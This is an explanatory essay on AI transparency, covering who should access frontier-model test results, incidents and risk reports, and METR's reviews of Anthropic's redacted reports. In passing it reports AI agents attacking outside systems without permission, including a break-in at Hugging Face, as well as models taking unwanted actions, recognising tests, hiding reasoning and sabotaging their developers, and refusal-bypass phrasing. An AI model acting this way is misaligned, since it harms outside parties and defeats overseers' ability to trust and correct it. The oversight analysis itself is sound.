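# Who Should Access and Evaluate Information About Frontier AI Capabilities and Risks

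## What AI companies know that others do not

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. Developers, the companies that train these models, include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A developer tests a model during training and before release, observes how it behaves when staff use it, and then decides how much of what it has found to make public. As KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted in November 2026, details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the AI companies.

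Developers now warn that their systems may soon be too sophisticated for people to control. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also disclosed a series of cases in which their models attacked outside websites and systems, or acted on them without permission.

### What the companies hold

Developers know the results of their own capability tests, which their safety policies rely on heavily. They estimate how much a model can do in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology, and compare the result with a threshold set in advance. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety policy. The public learned of this on August 18, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical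 capabilities* (2026).

Tests can miss how an unreleased model behaves in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another internal model, trained to work alone for long stretches, that took unwanted actions during limited use by staff. The company's existing tests had not caught the problem. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and restored access under closer monitoring.

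Training details include the data, methods and amount of computation used to train a model. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and many with far fewer (reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Developers guard such numbers because rivals can use them. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how well its models predict text, he conceded that it gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

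AI companies also know more than outsiders about how well their safeguards (filters, monitors and barriers) work when a model or a user misbehaves. In its August statement, OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used software tools. Customers could not have learned this by using ChatGPT.

Internal use of AI matters because developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development. More than 30,000 AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools, were working at the same time on its internal platform. In one week in July, 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. Anthropic measured these figures itself, and they appear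 in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

Information about incidents is the only kind that outsiders sometimes hold too, because victims have their own records, but each victim sees only its own case. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity more widely and notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Only OpenAI was in a position to put those cases together.

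Developers have the evidence about their models and the first chance to interpret it, but they do not know everything, and outsiders know some things too. OpenAI's tests missed behaviour in its own model, and Anthropic's researchers remain unsure how to read their own data on how fast their models are improving.

### Why a released product does not show it

Outsiders can learn some things without anyone's permission. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, points out that satellite data can show how a large computing cluster gets its power (Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). Anyone can also buy access to a released model and test it, but they will learn less from this than one might expect.

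AI companies sell their models with safeguards that make the models' capabilities harder to measure. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, a tester learns that the refusal works but very little about whether the underlying model could have given the answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and add that limits on how often a customer may query the model can leave a tester with too few results to conclude anything. By the time a customer can test the product, the developer has also already decided to release it.

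Some of the most informative models have not been released. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, data on several of its unreleased models. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had already stated in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, a document published with the model to report tests and safeguards, that its progress was 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR put the figure at 1.9 when it included the newer unreleased models, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

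The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small relative to the uncertainty, since METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi makes a more telling observation: someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that there had been a single jump, with progress otherwise no faster than before, but the internal models rule this out.

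Testers who can only query a model can miss problems even in that model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. They cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows what the test contains can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

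How far a tester gets into a model is therefore worth stating exactly, and the field has three terms for it.

- Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, without seeing its internals. Every chatbot user has it, and so does an evaluator who runs thousands of test questions through a programming interface.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal data or control, such as the probabilities behind the model's outputs or the ability to fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. With the probabilities, for instance, an evaluator can get a steadier measurement than from the sampled answers alone.
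- White-box access means full access to a model's internal states, with the ability to change them and retrain the model. An evaluator who has it can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, or look for harmful abilities that ordinary use leaves dormant.

The boundaries between types of access are not quite settled. Casper and colleagues, for example, count fine-tuning as white-box access. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. This type is easy to overlook, but it includes a good part of the information developers hold. A person with complete white-box access to Claude would still not know how many of Anthropic's agents were running last week or what they had been caught doing.

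Developers have reason to be careful about how much access they give auditors. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving aside the resources needed to do so.

### Who needs the information, and for what

Developers are the first to need information about a model's capabilities and risks, because they must decide whether to continue training the model, release it or restrict it. They can also use findings from outside reviewers, whose methods and expertise can reveal what a company's own tests miss.

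Governments want to know whether anyone in their territory is training a dangerous model, and whether it is secure against theft. Belfield adds that police, cybersecurity agencies and public services can prepare for a new model if they know it is coming. Several governments now have specialised bodies for this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test frontier models, while the European Commission's AI Office enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI.

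Independent evaluators, such as METR, are people or organizations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. They need enough access to tell whether a claim is true. They also need practical details, such as when training will end, so that they have staff free when the model is ready.

Academic researchers want to understand how the systems work and to repeat each other's experiments, so they need the same model to stay available after its developer has replaced it. Most academic evaluation used to rely on models whose parameters, data and methods were public. Some leading developers now keep most of those details private.

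Many employees can already see the information. An engineer can compare what the company publishes with what it does, which hardly anyone outside can do. But employees lack protection if they report a discrepancy.

Courts need evidence about a particular harm, such as what a model did and what its developer knew at the time. Liability rules may require a company to hand over this evidence, because a person injured by an AI system can hardly prove a case without it.

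The public's needs are broad and harder to define. Schools, universities and job centres could plan for a coming model. Customers and voters have to decide how far to trust the companies and what to ask of their governments. Few of them could use raw test data, so they depend on someone else to interpret it and need some reason to trust that person.

### Seeing, judging and publishing

Arguments about "transparency" often run together three questions that have different answers:

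1. Who may see the information?
2. Whose judgement of it counts, and for which decision?
3. Who may publish it?

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator can have extensive access to a company's information without being free to publish it. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information before METR's text reached a wider audience. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redaction had taken place, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

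Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would give away commercial secrets and might show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His safety argument is serious, but it supports the same redactions as the commercial argument, and readers who cannot see the missing evidence cannot tell how much of the redaction each one explains.

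The second question is about standing, an actor's recognised authority to have its judgement count in a particular decision. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had the access to form that opinion and the freedom to publish it, but access does not settle whether such an opinion should oblige Anthropic to do anything.

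Other actors differ in what they can see and what they can do with it. An employee may see a great deal but not be free to publish any of it. A judge can issue rulings that bind the company but sees only what the parties bring to court. A journalist can publish almost any information but must first obtain it.

### From proposals to legal duties

The case for giving governments access to this information took shape in 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that regulators could not govern a technology they did not understand, and that "regulatory visibility" should be one of the foundations of any rules. They described four ways to achieve it: giving companies a framework for voluntary disclosure, making reporting compulsory, auditing companies against established standards (directly or through third parties), and protecting whistleblowers who bring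 safety-critical information to the authorities. The paper's two dozen contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the proposal came partly from within the industry. *Frontier AI Regulation* also warned that a regulator that knows much less than the companies it oversees is liable to end up serving their interests.

Governments began with voluntary measures. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that Britain encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023. On 21 May 2024, in connection with a second summit, held in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai.

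The wording of these commitments has shaped much of the later argument. In Paragraph VII, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promise public transparency about how they assess and manage risk, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. If they cannot publish more detailed material, they should still share it, "as appropriate", with "trusted actors", including their home governments or a body those governments appoint. Under Paragraph VIII, they should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

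Under the commitments, different audiences may receive different amounts of information, but the company makes nearly every decision about how much. The company weighs commercial harm against social benefit, and nobody is responsible for checking the result. The commitments do not define what makes an actor trusted. They define a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI is the United States. Britain, which helped to broker the commitments, can receive these companies' unpublished information only if they decide to treat it as a trusted actor.

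Companies' record on voluntary promises soon looked patchy. In an earlier pledge to the Biden White House, they had promised to publish reports on all significant new public models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any account of its safety testing, and that OpenAI had issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Google may not have broken the pledge, which arguably set no deadline, but for those weeks outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model for safety.

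In 2025 and 2026, legal duties began to govern some of what companies had previously decided for themselves. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, though Charnock and colleagues complain that it does not specify what this means in practice. OpenAI now maintains one policy that sets out its own approach to severe risks and another, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that addresses legal requirements such as those of the EU AI Act.

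Outside assessment also grew over this period, mostly by invitation. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from cases marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea of giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. By November, METR had what it called "unprecedented access to internal data" at Anthropic, but it could publish less than half of the evidence it had found most important.

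## Deciding which audience receives which information

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same model. The public might get a summary, a regulator the full test report, and a rival company only a warning. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments let each company decide what each audience receives, but several proposals would specify this in advance.

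### Proposals for sorting the information

Belfield takes the period before training starts, when a company has plans and forecasts but no model, and lists eight things it could disclose:

- when training will begin and end
- how much computation it will use
- what the training data contain, such as biological sequences
- what capabilities the company expects, and whether they approach a risk threshold
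- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computing clusters are, who owns them and what powers them
- what protects the clusters and the model from theft and sabotage
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Belfield gives a firm answer for only a few of these. The testers' names can be public, because companies publish them after training anyway. A company should tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, but describe its security measures only to trusted actors such as its government. For dates, computation, data and expected capabilities, Belfield concludes that costs and benefits "must be weighed against one another", which is roughly the position the Seoul commitments had already taken.

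Belfield argues, more usefully, that a government can check these items against each other. Computation, data and training time together give a rough prediction of what a model will be able to do, so an official who has all of them can notice when the company's forecast does not match that prediction. Splitting the items among several recipients would prevent this check.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing recipients by the subject of the information. Only governments would receive information about development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, training data and planned uses. Governments, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society would receive information about risks and the measures against them, but the public would not. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work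 at Google DeepMind, and the proposal protects developers' commercial interests.

Sorting information by subject is difficult where the subjects overlap. A new technique for making a model follow instructions reduces risk, so rivals should hear of it, but it also makes a better product. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer examples instead of a precise boundary.

In June 2025, METR published its views in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* Earlier that year, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had called for transparency about unreleased models too, but accepted that developers need not share everything because openness sometimes weakens security. After examining four companies' internal models in early 2026, METR concluded that future assessments needed clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and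 to the public.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, mostly voluntary exchange in which all participants contribute and learn. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response means containing the damage.

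The distinction matters because a company will say less to its peers if its voluntary warnings can trigger a legal duty to report. But the Forum also uses the distinction to argue that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, whereas Kolt and colleagues list them among the things governments should receive. The Forum's position is convenient for its members. A near miss leaves no victim to complain, so a regulator will probably learn of it only from the developer.

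### The AI 2040 plan: total and filtered transparency

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, would publish almost everything. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would do this by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

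The plan, called AI 2040, depends on a deal between the United States and China that neither government would take on trust. Each must therefore be able to see what the other is doing with its computing power. Any arrangement must also keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) safe from hostile states, and leave consumers with access to frontier models. The AI Futures Project considers four arrangements:

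- **Total research transparency.** Nearly all research, including algorithms and code, is open to the public at once.
- **Filtered transparency.** Auditors see inside the research centres, and the public gets redacted reports.
- **Algorithmic security.** Researchers and auditors stay inside a secure site and may send nothing out except finished models.
- **Shut it all down.** Governments ban AI research that needs large amounts of computation, so there is little left to disclose.

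The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency. Companies would still own their data centres, but those used for research would be on shared campuses under American and Chinese monitoring. One database would hold material that nobody may read, such as the weights and some of the training data. Another would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the models' chains of thought. Anyone could request material from this second database, and anything that left the campus would also go into a free public archive. Members of the public could also buy computing time and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as the companies' researchers.

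This design would prevent theft by limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, with people bidding for shares of that capacity. A one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to send even using the full capacity, while a written analysis would take a moment. The design therefore protects large secrets, such as model weights, but not small ones, such as algorithms.

Under filtered transparency, the researchers and computers are both inside a guarded boundary. American and Chinese auditors can see enough to verify the deal and judge whether the work is safe. The only things that may leave are reports that both sides have approved, model weights going to the data centres that serve customers, and the researchers themselves. How much the public learns depends on the redactions. Even if these are light, outside scientists could not fully examine a company's safety arguments,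 and a fairly small group inside the boundary would have to spot the mistakes.

Filtering also protects secrets only to a limited extent, because researchers can share ideas from memory. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It calls these figures very rough and says that its staff are not security experts. If the figures are anywhere near right, filtering gives up much outside scrutiny for a modest gain in secrecy.

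Who should receive the information depends on which danger is worse. Leaked algorithms could help a covert project, but if only company employees understand the evidence, governments will have to take advice from the people they regulate. The AI Futures Project thinks bad regulation is the greater danger. It adds that companies would have little reason to race for secret algorithms if every discovery went straight to their competitors.

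Both arguments depend on the rest of the plan. Under the deal, the two governments would limit algorithmic progress, so there would be fewer dangerous discoveries to leak. A company that opened its research on its own today would give its algorithms to competitors who were still racing.

### Reasons for keeping information back

Publishing the details of a biology test can be dangerous because they may include steps towards making a pathogen, and even a vague report can draw attention to a form of misuse few people had considered. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the contents of biological test reports into three tiers. The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the kind of participants, the main findings and the study's limitations. Detailed methods and full descriptions of the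 threat go to trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. Instructions for exploiting a particular model go only to those who need them to make a decision, at least until the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period, such as twelve months, has passed.

The tiers work because a conclusion can often be shared without the method behind it. Reporting that a model gave novices substantial help, for example, warns people without helping anyone make a weapon. However, the Forum notes that a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat may be too sensitive to publish even in outline.

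Readers who get only a conclusion cannot see weaknesses in the tests behind it. OpenAI published the biological tests for its o1-preview model. An independent analyst quoted by Transformer could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could either. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions one attempt to address this problem, the STREAM standard, which lists what companies should share to show that their chemical and biological tests are rigorous.

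The hazard argument is also weaker when a company claims that its model *cannot* do something dangerous. Such a result gives criminals little to use, and outsiders have good reason to want to check it. The Forum reports that some experts would set a higher standard of openness for these claims.

Theft is a separate worry. None of these proposals would publish a frontier model's weights, so the argument is mostly about documents that might help someone steal them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sensibly distinguishes alignment methods, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, such as monitors that catch violations. A description of alignment methods will rarely reveal a weakness, but a detailed description of a monitor may show how to evade it. Keeping a cluster's location secret offers less and less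 protection because, as Belfield points out, a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training frontier models, so its size reveals its purpose.

Attackers may target anyone who receives information about frontier AI. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, an early plan for reports to the British government, would have let only a few officials see unredacted documents, under agreed rules for passing anything on. Mulani and Whittlestone, who wrote the plan, thought a leak from such a small unit was unlikely.

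Disclosing commercial secrets can affect safety as well as profit. If a company learns that a rival has moved much of its computing power to automated AI research, it may feel obliged to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose sharing such figures with regulators or under a confidentiality agreement, and publishing only summaries. Companies could publish some other facts after a short delay. Competitors would gain little from other useful information, such as the share of changes to a model's training process that a human expert reviews.

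A company's claim that information is commercially sensitive is not enough to justify withholding it. Developers often make this claim about their training data, but Belfield notes an allegation that openness would expose copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits. Avoiding embarrassment is an even weaker reason to withhold information, at least from a regulator. Charnock and colleagues accept that keeping reports confidential cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate, but identifying inadequate practices is a large part of a regulator's job.

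Government secrecy also has drawbacks. In August 2026 the White House reviewed its framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warned the government might be giving some companies a head start.

A duty to disclose could also discourage developers from looking for problems, since a company that runs no test has no bad result to report. Kolt and colleagues raise this worry, as do Mulani and Whittlestone, and the AI Futures Project concedes that total transparency might make companies avoid research that could embarrass them. This is plausible, but neither Kolt and colleagues nor Mulani and Whittlestone cite a case of it happening.

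To reduce the risk, Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from reports that go to competitors and outside experts, though readers may still guess who wrote them. They would also protect companies from liability arising from taking part in the scheme. That protection would have to be narrow, because broad protection could leave an injured person without a claim. A rule can also require developers to run the test as well as report the result. Developers could then not avoid bad news by declining to test, though they could still run the test badly. Kolt and colleagues would add penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with independent auditors to help detect it.

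### What developers tell one another

Sharing information between rivals has been an official aim since 2023, when AI companies promised the White House that they would "work toward information sharing" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards, as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule under which only developers that contribute information may receive it. This gives companies a reason to join and stops them from learning from others without sharing anything themselves.

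Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement of this kind in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives a warning may use it only for safety and security, for example to write better tests or strengthen its filters. The Forum reports concrete improvements in the first year but does not describe any, and outsiders cannot tell whether recipients keep to the permitted uses. Governments are not yet part of the arrangement.

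OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to counter distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. Cooperation is easy here because all three lose money to copying. Reporting a flaw in its own model is riskier for a developer, and the benefit is less certain.

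Competition law makes companies more cautious. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, and proposes legal protections for such cooperation. American officials have been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work, and offered to meet any company with a concern.

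Officials can follow a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which treated properly designed exchanges of technical threat information as unlikely to break antitrust law. By that standard, it should be legal for companies to warn each other about a new way around a model's safeguards. It is much less clear that they could legally agree on when to release a model or how fast to develop the next one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that this question was still being debated in November 2026. As Belfield suggests, companies can avoid part of the problem by sharing information through a government or in public.

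Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### One finding, four audiences

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure. It recruits 100 people without training in biology and gives them a harmless substitute for the real task. Fifty use the model and fifty use only the internet. Thirty succeed with the model and ten without it. The testers also find a way of phrasing questions that gets past the model's refusals.

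The example is invented, but the schemes of the Forum and of Kolt and colleagues give a fair idea of who would receive what.

| Audience | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The type of trial, who took part, the overall result, the risk level before and after safeguards, and the trial's limitations | Compare the result with the company's safety policy, and question a decision to release the model |
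| A regulator | The full report, the biological data used in training, the intended users, the safeguards and the phrasing that defeats them | Ask for more tests, alert biosecurity officials and use any legal powers it has |
| An independent evaluator | The tasks, scoring rules and detailed results, along with access to the model | Repeat parts of the trial and judge whether the conclusion follows |
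| Rival developers | A warning about the kind of help the model gave, the design of the test and the safeguards that worked | Test their own models and strengthen their filters |

People who accept these schemes can still disagree about how much the public should see. The Frontier Model Forum would let a company publish little more than an overall risk level once a model has crossed a danger threshold. Yet it also recommends stating how people perform without the model, because readers need the comparison and it probably adds no risk. In this case, readers would learn far more from "thirty against ten" than from "high risk", and nobody could reconstruct the procedure from those figures.

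Kolt and colleagues would withhold the model's architecture and training data from rival companies but share details of the test, including any extra training and software tools the testers used to bring out the model's abilities. A competitor could use those details to make its own models safer or more capable. The phrasing that gets past the model's refusals might also work on other companies' models, which is a good reason to warn them, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

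Under total research transparency, anyone could request the prompts and chains of thought from the trial unless somebody had classed them as sensitive. The AI 2040 plan allows withholding a small amount of sensitive information besides the weights, so even its most open version would need a person to sort dangerous details from harmless ones. Under filtered transparency, American and Chinese auditors could examine the trial, and the public would see a version that both sides had approved.

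For now, developers mostly decide who receives which information, and they may promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy for a model that poses a serious and uncontrolled risk to public safety. The company says it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this would help, and that the information "may include" test results. The assessment gave this commitment half marks because its wording was vague.

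## What the public can read

The public can read two main kinds of document about a frontier model's risks. A system card is published with a particular model, while a risk report appears every few months and may cover several models. Developers write both, so a company that wants to release a model also chooses which of its tests to describe.

### System cards and risk reports

Much of a system card consists of test results, which the developer compares with the thresholds in its safety policy. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, describes an exercise in which teams used the model on hard scientific problems, including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the main results. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders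 estimated that repeating the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No team's report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second, higher threshold for biological weapons. Zvi agreed, but complained that the company had not made clear what number would have crossed it. Readers can see that the new model helps more than the old one, but not how close it is to the threshold.

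They can also compare a card with earlier ones, notice when the company has dropped a test, and repeat any public test on the released model. They cannot read the transcripts behind a score or find out which tests the company ran but did not report.

Risk reports rely more on argument. Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 to practice for obligations it might later take on under its safety policy. Four named authors wrote it and two others reviewed it internally (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). In its current policy, the company promises a report every three to six months, covering threats, evidence, safeguards and past decisions. But Anthropic can change that policy at any time, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, advises readers to treat it as a plan rather than a set of commitments.

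Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models (ones that act against their developer's intentions), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The argument about misalignment has eight main claims, and a careful reader can see which matter most. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned in all settings and nobody knew. The argument therefore depends heavily on another claim, that such misalignment is very unlikely.

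Anthropic's own testing of how its models behave is part of the evidence for that claim. The company acknowledges that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test and perhaps behave better during it, may be more common than it believes. Readers can identify this weakness, but they would need the test data to judge how serious it is.

A risk report can also reveal facts that outsiders would probably never have discovered. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters had not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access without the filters and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic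 deserves credit for the disclosure, but the public learned of the gap months after it had ended.

### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on how much they reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 developers out of 100, using a report on one flagship model from each. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared the other six, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025)).

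Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40, well down on the previous year. A longer article under the same title by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives xAI and Midjourney scores of 14, among the lowest in the index's history. Neither company disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. All 13 companies said little or nothing about the environmental and social effects of their models.

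Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because the industry as a whole has no strong incentive either way. But in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell to other businesses scored on average about five times as many points as the other nine on "upstream" matters, meaning what goes into building a model. Those developers may have an incentive to be transparent because their customers demand this information, though four companies are too few to be sure.

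The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could earn points for an honest account of weak safeguards. The total also combines subjects that matter to different readers, such as environmental effects and dangerous capabilities. The scores are a year old and refer to models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced. One of the lead authors, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, but the team had finalised all the scores by then.

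### How an outsider can check a redacted report

When a company removes parts of a risk report, readers cannot tell whether the missing passages would have changed their minds. The company can address this by letting an outsider read the full version, judge the argument and say publicly whether the redactions matter. METR did this for Anthropic's pilot report, which argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes each step of the review.

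On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the complete draft, with the proposed redactions and their replacement text. Anthropic also gave the team its internal review, sample data from its misalignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for autonomy.

METR then listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. For example, it asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability, and whether training had penalised the model for mentioning deception in its chain of thought. A model penalised for this might learn to stop writing such thoughts down but still act on them. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. It asked Anthropic to show the answers to its own employees, who might recognise a false one.

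As a further check, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. METR had conducted only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency, but one interview is weak evidence.

The questions did expose a mistake in Anthropic's first answer, which was that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised sections of its report. This mattered because Anthropic was arguing that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

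METR had to take other answers on trust. Anthropic used estimates of "effective compute" to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance if algorithms had stayed the same. Anthropic explained some of its method, but METR could not directly verify the figures.

For the redactions, Anthropic asked METR to comment on four things:

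- what kind of information the company had removed, and how much
- whether its stated reasons were good ones
- whether it had struck a fair balance between its own interests and the public's
- whether any of the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from one another. METR accepted Anthropic's two reasons for them, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets, and thought the balance reasonable. Of the redacted material, only the effective-compute estimates and some details about Opus 4.1 mattered to METR's assessment. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise these, and Anthropic did so in part in the final report. Anthropic marked each redaction in the text, and METR confirmed this, so readers had some assurance that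 nothing else had changed.

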